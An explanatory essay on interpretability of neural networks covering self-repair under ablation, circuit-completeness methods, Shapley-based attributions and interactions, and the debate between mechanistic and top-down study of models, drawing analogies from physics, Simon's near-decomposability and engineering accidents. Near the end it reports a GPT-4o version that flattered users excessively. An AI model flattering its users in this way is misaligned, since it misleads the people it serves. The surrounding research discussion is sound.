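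Both studies used narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated individual attention heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. To measure self-repair, they subtracted the change in a head's direct effect from the change in the correct word's score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

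Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but the amount was hard to predict. It varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the model's prediction.

Some of the repair doesn't involve another component doing the missing head's job. Before computing the scores, these models divide their activity by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the remaining activity ends up 2 per cent larger. The new score is

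(15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79

so the loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the repair. A weak response to ablation is therefore not enough to show that a network has a spare part. It does show that the response to one ablation is an unreliable measure of what a head contributes when nothing is broken.

### AND, OR and addition

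These experiments used small or old models, but newer work has built a method around their main difficulty. Researchers looking for a circuit try to find the smallest set of connections that lets a model do a task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these connections by how they combine at the component that receives them.

| How two connections combine | Output with neither | Output with one | Output with both |
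|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND (both are necessary) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Noising starts with both connections working and removes one, so it compares the last two columns. Denoising starts with neither and restores one, so it compares the first two. Chen and colleagues run both tests and classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as additive if both do.

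Most earlier methods relied on noising and could miss part of an OR relation. Some go through the connections one by one and discard any that seem unnecessary. With an OR pair, such a search discards whichever connection it tries first and then has to keep the other, so two searches of the same model can end with different circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches from 30 random starting points, and combining noising with denoising made the circuits more alike.

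They also checked the classification by removing connections in GPT-2 small during the Mary and John task. For AND relations, removing two connections to the same component did about as much damage as removing one. For additive relations, removing two did considerably more damage. Removing one OR connection did very little. These results roughly match the table's predictions and are encouraging for one-at-a-time tests, provided researchers run them from both baselines. The OR connections also tended to come from heads with the same function, and the AND connections from heads with different functions, which fits the idea that OR relations contain backups.

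The benefits so far are modest. Removing a new circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing an older circuit of the same size, so the new circuits had captured more of what the model uses. But the new circuits were no better at doing the task by themselves, and Chen and colleagues describe their own contribution as largely theoretical.

The results also don't show how common each type of connection is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another found far more additive connections. The classification depends on keeping the same number of connections from both tests, because a much longer list from one test would include additive connections missing from the other.

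Some relations don't fit the table. Two connections that work like the switches of the staircase lamp give outputs of 0, 1 and 0 when neither, one or both are removed. Both tests detect a change, so the method would classify the connections as additive, even though removing both has no effect. Recording whether the output rises or falls in each test would prevent this mistake.

With three components, even testing single changes from both baselines may not be enough. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of them are working. Removing one from the full set leaves the output at 1, and restoring one to the empty set leaves it at 0. These tests would suggest that none of the three does anything.

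Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point in *Position*, using the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. People can look at them, weigh them and pick them up without finding a difference until they try a magnet. Similarly, ablating a circuit shows how that edit changes a model's average behaviour on the prompts tested. If an edit makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, it doesn't follow that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new way of getting round the model's refusals.

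Joshi and colleagues also think that, without further controlled evidence, researchers largely can't verify claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt if someone had edited the model. That seems too pessimistic for a single edit, because researchers can make the edit and rerun the network on the same prompt, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. But they can't do this for every combination of edits.

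### Dividing the credit between words

Researchers can also explain a model's answer by hiding parts of the input instead of parts of the network. The most popular methods give each word or other input a single score based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among the members of a team. The calculation starts with no words, adds them one at a time in some order, and measures how much each one changes the model's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

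Suppose a model rates how positive a phrase is.

| Words the model sees | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | 3 |
| "not good" | −2 |

There are only two orders. "Not" changes the rating by −1 if it comes first and by −2 − 3 = −5 if it comes second. "Good" changes it by 3 if it comes first and by −2 + 1 = −1 if it comes second. So:

Shapley value of "not" = (−1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −3

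Shapley value of "good" = (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1

The values add up to −2, the rating of the whole phrase, which is one reason people like them. But they are bad at predicting what happens when you remove a word. Removing "not", which has a value of −3, should raise the rating from −2 to 1, but the model rates "good" by itself at 3. The value of 1 for "good" also doesn't show that the word raises the rating by itself and lowers it after "not".

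The Shapley interaction index keeps the combined effect separate. For two words with no others around them, it is the same difference as before:

−2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4

Each word's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of this, or −2. That makes the value −1 − 2 = −3 for "not" and 3 − 2 = 1 for "good."

In a longer text, the interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. Write v(S) for the output when the model sees only the words in a set S. For words i and j, the interaction in the context S is

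v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

The index averages this interaction over all contexts of each size, and then over the sizes. Suppose we add the word "only" to the example, and the model rates "only" at 0, "not only" at −1, "only good" at 3 and "not only good" at 3. With "only" present, the interaction between "not" and "good" is 3 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = 1. Without it, the interaction is −4. The index is the average of the two, −1.5, which doesn't match the interaction in either phrase.

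Oh measured how much a single score per input can leave out. Across eight real data sets, he compared pairs of inputs with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. In 45 to 57 per cent of the pairs, the two inputs affected the model's output in different ways. For example, one might have the same effect alone as it did alongside the other inputs, while the second had an effect only in combination with them. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect by itself, and the extra effect of combining it with a person's other details changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

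The method in *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) feeds each input through the network with the others set to a baseline, then uses the results to draw a curve showing how the prediction depends on that input. It reports whatever the curves can't explain as a separate remainder instead of dividing the interactions among the inputs, so people can at least see how much the curves leave out.

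### Which interactions do networks learn?

Contexts also matter for what networks learn. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) split the Shapley interaction index by the size of the context, which they call the order of the interaction. A high-order interaction in their sense still involves two inputs, but with nearly all the other inputs present.

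In networks that process images, text and three-dimensional shapes, pairs of inputs interacted strongly when almost none or almost all of the other inputs were present, but only weakly when about half were.

Their explanation is that networks get a less consistent training signal in the middle. For any two patches in an image divided into 12, there is one way to hide all 10 of the others and one way to show them all, but there are 252 ways to show five. The network may need to combine the pair differently in each of those 252 cases, so training adjustments tend to conflict.

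Part of the dip could come from the way the measure works. The strength at each size is based on an average over contexts, in which positive and negative interactions cancel. This can't happen at a size with only one context, but it could lower the measured strength at a size with 252, even if the two patches interact strongly in many of those contexts.

Deng and colleagues also trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders. Networks that relied on small contexts did better on new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Those that relied on large contexts fitted their training data better and captured structure better. This makes it harder to dismiss interactions as a flaw that better training would remove, since a network that relies less on the more complicated ones is also worse at capturing structure.

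### Searching a thousand words

According to *SPEX*, earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle around 1,000. It looks only for the most important interactions, usually among fewer than five inputs, and writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words that matters. It adds a term when an even number of the term's words are visible and subtracts it when an odd number are.

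For "not good", the terms are 1.5 for "not", −0.5 for "good" and −1 for the pair. When both words are visible, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair's term doesn't, so the sum is −1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −2. When only "good" is visible, its term and the pair's term change sign, so the sum is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.

SPEX finds the terms by hiding many selections of words and recording the model's output for each. It chooses the selections using an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover a message sent over a noisy line. If only a few terms matter, the pattern of changes in the output reveals which words belong to each one, so SPEX doesn't have to try every group.

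With the paper's settings, SPEX needs roughly 38,000 runs of the model to explain its output for a single 1,000-word text. That is a lot for one output, but it is far fewer than the nearly 500,000 pairs that a thousand words form, and SPEX can also find larger groups. Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to need fewer runs.

### The price of a guarantee

Finding a few large interactions does not rule out others. In medicine or lending, someone may want proof that certain inputs determine a decision, however the other inputs vary within an agreed range. Such a proof covers every combination of changes to those other inputs, which tests that change one input at a time cannot do, no matter how many are run.

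In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs with this guarantee. It is fairly easy in additive networks, where each input contributes separately. Suppose a loan applicant scores 5 points above the cut-off, and changes to four inputs could lower the score by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. The two smallest losses total 3 points, and adding the next makes 6. At most two inputs can therefore vary without any risk of the score falling below the cut-off, and the smallest explanation consists of the other two.

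If inputs interact, changing two of them might lower a score by 1 and 2 points separately but by 10 together, so tests have to cover combinations. In an additive network, where inputs don't interact, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, interactions can make that number grow exponentially in the worst case, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of inputs.

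They found two ways around this. The first is to treat each group of interacting inputs as one large input, which works when the groups are small and separate. The second is to require a stricter guarantee than necessary, one that holds even if an input that takes part in two interactions could have a different value in each. Suppose one term of the score is −2 when an input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another term is 3 when the input is 0 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the input can vary safely. The stricter test adds the two worst cases, gets −4 and requires the input to be fixed. This test sometimes fixes more inputs than necessary, but it never gives a false guarantee.

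On nine data sets, Refaeli and colleagues compared these methods with a common shortcut that releases one input at a time and keeps it released if the guarantee still holds. The shortcut's result depends on the order in which it tries the inputs, as does the result of searching for circuits one connection at a time. When the interactions formed small groups, the new method found smaller explanations on average in all nine data sets and was faster in seven. For a data set on home loans, it needed 21 per cent of the inputs, while two versions of the shortcut needed 55 and 62 per cent. The stricter guarantee gave the smallest explanations in only four of the nine data sets.

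These networks handled tables of data and were designed so that people could list their interactions. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Even in these simpler networks, explanations took more computation as the interactions grew larger. In a model of bicycle hire, allowing four inputs to interact instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent but made explanations much harder to compute.

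### Predicting untried combinations

The most direct way to test an explanation is to use it to predict the result of a joint change that wasn't used to produce it. To test SPEX this way, the researchers hid 10,000 random selections of words or sentences in each text and compared the model's outputs with SPEX's predictions. They used film reviews and two sets of reading questions, which they chose because the answers depend on combinations. On long texts, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each input separately. On short texts, other methods that include interactions could come close, but the computation they needed rose steeply with length.

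However, random selections hide about half of the input. With 1,000 words, almost every selection hides between 450 and 550. The score therefore provides very little information about what happens when only two or three words are removed from a text, which is what most people would want to know. Deng and colleagues also found that interactions between pairs were weakest when about half of the input was hidden.

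In another test in the same study, the researchers used each explanation to choose a few inputs whose joint removal from the whole text should change the output most, then removed them. On the reading questions, with texts divided into 32 to 63 parts, removing the inputs chosen using SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen using any other method. On film reviews, SPEX did about as well as methods that consider only single words and pairs. These results show that SPEX can find influential groups, but not that it accurately predicts the size of their effect.

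Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by removing the same group of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then checking whether the two still performed similarly. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, it should have matched the model whichever heads they removed. Their circuit did better than a simpler one that could also do the task, but it failed the hardest of these tests.

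Later researchers have often replaced this test with the easier one of removing the entire circuit from the model and measuring how much performance drops. According to Chen and colleagues, one reason is that there are too many groups of components to try them all, and a small sample may give an unreliable result. But removing the entire circuit is only one joint change, so it can't show whether the explanation would correctly predict the effects of other joint changes.

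## Can a better description make the interactions disappear?

Every test so far began with a list of components that somebody chose, and the components on a different list might have fewer interactions. Physicists often say they understand a system once they have found variables that barely affect one another. If they are right, strong interactions may only be a sign of a bad description, and people should look for a better description instead of learning to predict the interactions.

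This works well for the staircase lamp. We can record whether the two switch positions differ and whether the downstairs switch is up, instead of recording the position of each switch.

| | Downstairs down | Downstairs up |
|---|---|---|
| Switches match | 0 | 0 |
| Switches differ | 1 | 1 |

The interaction is now 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, where before it was −2.

The trick is a little too easy, because a version of it works on any system. For a system of 20 on-off components, we could define a single variable as "the output is 1", and it would predict the output without any interaction. But finding its value from the components would take the full table of 1,048,576 rows, so the difficulty would only have moved into the definition. A new description helps only if its variables are easy to work out and still don't interact in cases that weren't used to choose them. "Match or differ" does well by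 this standard, and it even extends to a stairwell with more switches, where the lamp is on when an odd number of them are up.

### Two masses and three springs

Two equal masses sit in a row between two walls. A spring of strength k ties each mass to the nearer wall, and a spring of strength c ties the masses to each other. If x1 and x2 are the distances that the masses have moved to the right of their resting positions, then

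m × acceleration of x1 = −k × x1 − c × (x1 − x2)

m × acceleration of x2 = −k × x2 − c × (x2 − x1)

Both positions appear in both equations, so we can't solve one without the other. Take m = k = 1 and c = 0.5, with no friction. If we hold the second mass still and pull the first, the first swings for ever with a squared frequency of k + c = 1.5. If we let both masses move, the first mass's swings shrink until, after about one and a half swings, it is almost still and the second is swinging as widely as the first did at the start. Then the motion passes back to the first mass.

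Adding the two equations makes the middle spring cancel out, and subtracting them counts it twice:

m × acceleration of (x1 + x2) = −k × (x1 + x2)

m × acceleration of (x1 − x2) = −(k + 2c) × (x1 − x2)

The sum and the difference now change independently, each like a single mass on a single spring. The squared frequency is k/m for the sum and (k + 2c)/m for the difference, which here are 1 and 2. The complicated exchange of motion between the masses is the combination of these two steady oscillations as they go in and out of step.

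Whether the masses interacted depends, as before, on the combining rule. They interacted if the rule is that each mass moves as it would with the other held still. But if we pull both masses, the resulting motion is exactly the sum of the motions we would get by pulling each one separately, so they don't interact under an additive rule. This additivity is also why the new variables work. Physicists can separate any frictionless arrangement of masses and ideal springs in the same way, however large.

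Real springs often stiffen when somebody stretches them a long way. Suppose that each wall spring pulls back with a force of k × x + b × x³. The equation for the sum then gains an extra pull of

b × (x1³ + x2³)

If both masses are at 0.5, the sum is 1 and the extra pull is 0.25 × b. If one mass is at 1 and the other at 0, the sum is still 1 but the extra pull is b. So the sum's motion again depends on the difference. For most nonlinear systems, no other choice of variables removes such interactions exactly.

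A few nonlinear systems are exceptions. Gravity doesn't increase in proportion to distance, but the motion of two bodies still separates exactly into the motion of their centre of mass and their motion relative to each other. With three bodies, the centre of mass still moves independently, but nobody can separate the remaining motion in general.

An approximate separation can also be good enough. If k and b are both 1 and a mass moves by 0.1, the extra pull is a hundredth of the ordinary one, so the sum and the difference are almost independent for small swings.

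### Nearly separate parts

In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable". Their parts fall into groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through totals or averages.

Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles in the same room let a lot through. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each, at 14 and 26 degrees in one room and 8 and 12 degrees in the other. Heat passing through a partition changes the temperature of the cubicle on each side by 1 degree an hour for every degree of difference between them. The wall between the rooms separates the 26-degree and 8-degree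 cubicles, and heat passing through it changes their temperatures by 0.01 degrees an hour for every degree of difference.

After three hours, the two cubicles in each room agree to within a tenth of a degree, while the rooms' averages still differ by 9.7 degrees. That gap falls to 4.9 degrees after three days and 0.9 after ten. Swapping the starting temperatures of 14 and 26 degrees would have changed the gap after three hours by less than a tenth of a degree. To predict the second room's temperature next week, all we need to know about the first room is therefore its average temperature, and one thermometer in each room is enough.

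Simon thought firms, economies and chemicals were like this too. Breaking the covalent bonds within a molecule typically takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds between molecules, so chemists can often treat molecules as units. He noted an exception in economics, where households buy from almost every industry and so link them all.

He also accepted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought they were common in nature because complicated things form much faster from stable pieces than from scratch. But he raised the possibility that complex systems without this structure exist and largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, the success of this approach partly reflects which systems people have managed to explain.

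Another of his examples shows how much separable parts can help. A safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings, and a burglar trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, she needs about 500. The door still opens only when all ten dials are right, but the burglar can now also observe how many dials have clicked, and each dial contributes to that number separately.

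*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that nonlinearity makes it hard to separate the influences between connected subsystems, because small differences can have large consequences. Simon's building avoids this problem, since heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature. If one room had a sprinkler that switched on at 60 degrees and the room was already at 59.9, a little heat from next door could flood it. So the links between groups must be weak, and their effects on whatever people want to predict must also be small.

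### What matters at a larger scale?

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that scientists who know those laws can reconstruct everything else from them. He thought that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws.

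One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. According to quantum mechanics, the nitrogen can leak through the base to the other side, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen is twice as heavy and turns over at a tenth of that rate. If fluorine then replaces the hydrogen, nobody can detect any turning. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms keeps its left-handed or right-handed form, although the laws that govern it treat left and right alike. The same laws govern all these molecules, but someone who had studied only ammonia would wrongly expect the sugar to switch forms too.

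He also pointed out that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance, after they knew all the laws they needed. This is good evidence that deriving the behaviour of a whole from the laws of its parts can be extremely difficult. But physicists did explain superconductivity with those laws, so it isn't emergent in Broad's sense. *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022), in which eight scientists describe emergent phenomena in their own fields, gives a stronger version of Anderson's argument, that "we cannot infer the field of chemistry from our knowledge of physics". That goes too far, since Heitler and London inferred the bond between two hydrogen atoms from physics.

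Anderson's essay gives some support to both sides. Knowing how a few particles behave was not enough to understand a large number of them. Physicists filled the gap by finding new concepts that have no clear meaning for three or four atoms, such as the rigidity of a crystal, rather than by predicting one interaction after another.

Renormalisation is a systematic way to find out which details matter at larger scales. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) credits Kenneth Wilson with putting together, in 1971, the version for phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. Physicists merge or remove the smallest parts of a system, work out how the remaining parts affect one another, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat.

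Imagine two long rows of atoms, where each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. The strength of the link between two neighbours is the share of the time that they match minus the share that they don't. Every link in the first row has a strength of 0.6, while the strengths in the second alternate between 0.9 and 0.4. In both rows, whether one pair matches is independent of whether the next pair does.

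We can now ignore every second atom. Two of the remaining neighbours match if both links between them match or if neither does, so the strengths of the two links multiply. The first row gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rows are identical at this scale and any larger one, so we don't need to know about the alternating links. Two more rounds reduce the strength to 0.13 and then to 0.017, so distant atoms are practically independent.

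In a two- or three-dimensional magnet, large blocks of atoms become independent above a critical temperature, as in the row. Below it, most of them line up. But at the critical temperature itself, neighbouring blocks affect one another as strongly at one scale as at the next. Physicists can still ignore many details, such as the shape of the grid the atoms sit on, but not the interactions. Renormalisation therefore supports only part of the objection, since a simpler description may still include interactions.

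A bad choice of what to ignore can even create new interactions. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that dropping atoms from a two-dimensional magnet, as we did with the row, produces an exact description with links between distant atoms. Physicists can delete those links to simplify the description, but then it is no longer exact. On a square grid, dropping atoms also produces interactions among four atoms at once, which the original magnet didn't have.

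### Interfaces and ways around them

Engineers can build systems from parts that barely interact, often by using interfaces, which specify what one part may send to another. A programmer who uses a sorting function, for example, needs to know only that a list goes in and a sorted list comes out. If 100 components can all affect one another, there are 4,950 pairs that can interact. If engineers divide them into ten groups of ten that communicate only through interfaces, there are 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 pairs of groups.

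This works as long as nothing gets around the interface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to finding hazards in engineered systems, list what must be true before engineers can safely analyse the parts separately and combine the results:

- Each part operates independently.
- Each part acts the same when someone examines it alone as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
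- Engineers can examine the interactions in pairs and combine them into a total.

An aircraft's weight meets these conditions, as expected of a property that passes Wimsatt's tests for an aggregate. Leveson and Thomas accept that the conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines. They argue that software has made systems so complex that safety often does not meet the conditions, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

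The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect landing, so that its software could shut down the engines. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software's engineers had set it to start early to spread out the processor's work. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

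A stranger case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and tow trucks had to pull the cars off at the other end. The device worked properly, but its designers presumably hadn't considered that a parked car might be on a ferry.

Engineers sometimes go wrong by assuming that one part's failure won't affect the others. When a battery malfunctioned on an aircraft in 2013, the fault also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal valves. Suppose the battery and the smoke system each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail, but if the battery's failure always disables the smoke system, the real chance is at least 1 in 1,000.

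These cases show that an interface controls only the interactions its designers thought of. Leveson and Thomas chose them because something went wrong, so they don't show how often analyzing parts separately misleads engineers.

### Should people study neural networks from the top down?

*Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* proposes that training a language model produces interfaces between parts that do different jobs, even though nobody designs them. The post compares two parts of a network to a customer and a sculptor who have agreed on a number for each statue. Ordering by number works only if "1" always means the same statue. If parts of a network also use consistent codes, researchers who decipher one code could read everything sent in it.

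This proposal includes no experiments. One reader, who had spent five years with the source code of the database MySQL, doubted that working software needs clear boundaries. He pointed to a heavily used function with more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. Another reader replied that comments in the function divide it into five phases, and that a condition the first reader had quoted combined only a few terms. We can't learn much about neural networks from either argument, since people wrote the database.

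Hendrycks and Hiscott are much less hopeful about working up from the parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that researchers should study large AI models from the top down, as scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by following every molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a multi-terabyte model into a paragraph without losing the rare cases that are often the most dangerous.

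They list results that disappointed researchers. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind needed months to find components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In a typical version, researchers give a model pairs of prompts, such as one telling it to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest, and average the differences in its activity. They can then change how the model behaves by adding this average to its activity or subtracting it. The AI Frontiers essay says that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack.

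Describing the weather with large-scale variables, such as pressure, temperature and wind, lets forecasters ignore individual molecules, but it doesn't make the interactions disappear. These variables interact strongly and nonlinearly, so computers have to calculate their effects on one another across millions of points. Even then, tiny errors ruin a detailed forecast after a couple of weeks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest evidence is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers. They conclude that we learn much less from the parts than from how they are organised. But the models could also behave much the same because their layers compensate for one another. Removing 11 layers of GPT-2 small together did far more harm than removing any one of them. An overall description that ignored the layers wouldn't predict this.

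The essay's concern about rare cases also applies to its own method, since a single pattern for honesty is a very compressed description of a model. The experiments on representation engineering show that researchers can use such patterns to influence behaviour, but not that the patterns are independent of one another. To test this, researchers would have to strengthen two patterns separately and then together, and compare the results. The essay mentions no such test.

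In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to sceptics in general. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists haven't given up on living things. This is encouraging, but the 6502 processor is also man-made, closed and deterministic, and the neuroscientists' methods still didn't reveal how it works.

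His examples of progress are better evidence. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for examining image classifiers to build a classifier that beat the existing record. Researchers also designed better versions of a different kind of language model by using the discovery of "induction heads", which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text. These cases show that people can improve networks by studying their insides, but not that anyone has understood a whole network.

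Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, he had no example of interpretability succeeding in safety. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and nobody was publicly known to have found a circuit responsible. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the longer term. He and the top-down camp are fairly close on what to do now.

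### A dial for the level of detail

Greenspan and colleagues want a method that works at several scales, so that researchers don't have to choose between studying neurons and studying overall behaviour. Sparse autoencoders already offer a rough version of this. A small one might find a single "scientist" feature that a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others. The team hopes to adapt renormalisation so that researchers can choose a level of detail, rank the features that matter at that level and calculate how much the discarded details could change the result.

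Ideally, researchers could guarantee that if the features they keep stay fixed, changing the details they discard would not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. This would rule out a dangerous behaviour that depends only on the discarded details. Greenspan and colleagues think that a guarantee about probabilities is more realistic. It would be weaker, because a guarantee that holds 99.99 per cent of the time could still fail on an input that an attacker finds.

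Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense. In a magnet, it is obvious which atoms are close together and what it means to look from further away. But in a language model, "close" could refer to words in a text, features with similar activity or something else, and researchers don't yet know which choice would work. Greenspan and colleagues also call the separation between scales "non-trivial" and say researchers must check it. They expect strict versions to hold first in toy models.

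Researchers can steer models with large-scale patterns, and they can sometimes choose features that interact less, as they did with the crosscoder penalty. But no experiment has yet produced a set of features that is both nearly independent and detailed enough to explain how a large language model works.

### How do people find independent variables?

Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that to find variables that don't interact, people usually have to know how the original ones do. Suppose we test each of the two masses while holding the other still. Both have a squared frequency of 1.5, which is k + c when m = 1. We would see the same value if k = 1 and c = 0.5, or if k = 1.5 and there were no middle spring. Repeating these tests would not tell us that the masses affect each other, let alone that the sum and difference of their displacements are independent.

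The right variables also change when the system does. If the second mass is twice as heavy as the first, the sum and the difference are no longer independent. With the same springs as before, the combinations that work are approximately

x1 + 3.56 × x2 and x1 − 0.56 × x2

To calculate these numbers, we need both masses and the strengths of all three springs. Someone who knew only that the sum and difference were independent in the original system could predict its motion perfectly, but wouldn't know how to predict it after one of the parts changed.

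The reply has limits. In 1662, Robert Boyle reported that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. He discovered this law by studying the gas as a whole, without knowing how molecules interact. People can therefore find good large-scale variables without first working out the interactions among the parts. But they still have to observe the parts together, since nobody could have found Boyle's law by studying one molecule at a time.

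They also have to test whether the new variables are independent, and over what range. Boyle's law works well for thin gases but fails when a gas is so dense that the forces between its molecules matter. Testing the stiffening springs with small pulls would show that the sum and the difference hardly affect each other. With pulls ten times as large, the extra force would be as strong as the ordinary one, and the sum and the difference would noticeably affect each other.

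For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing a description by changing the details it leaves out and checking whether the behaviour stays nearly the same. They would have to change many details together, because some may have no effect until all of them change, like the keys to the vault door.
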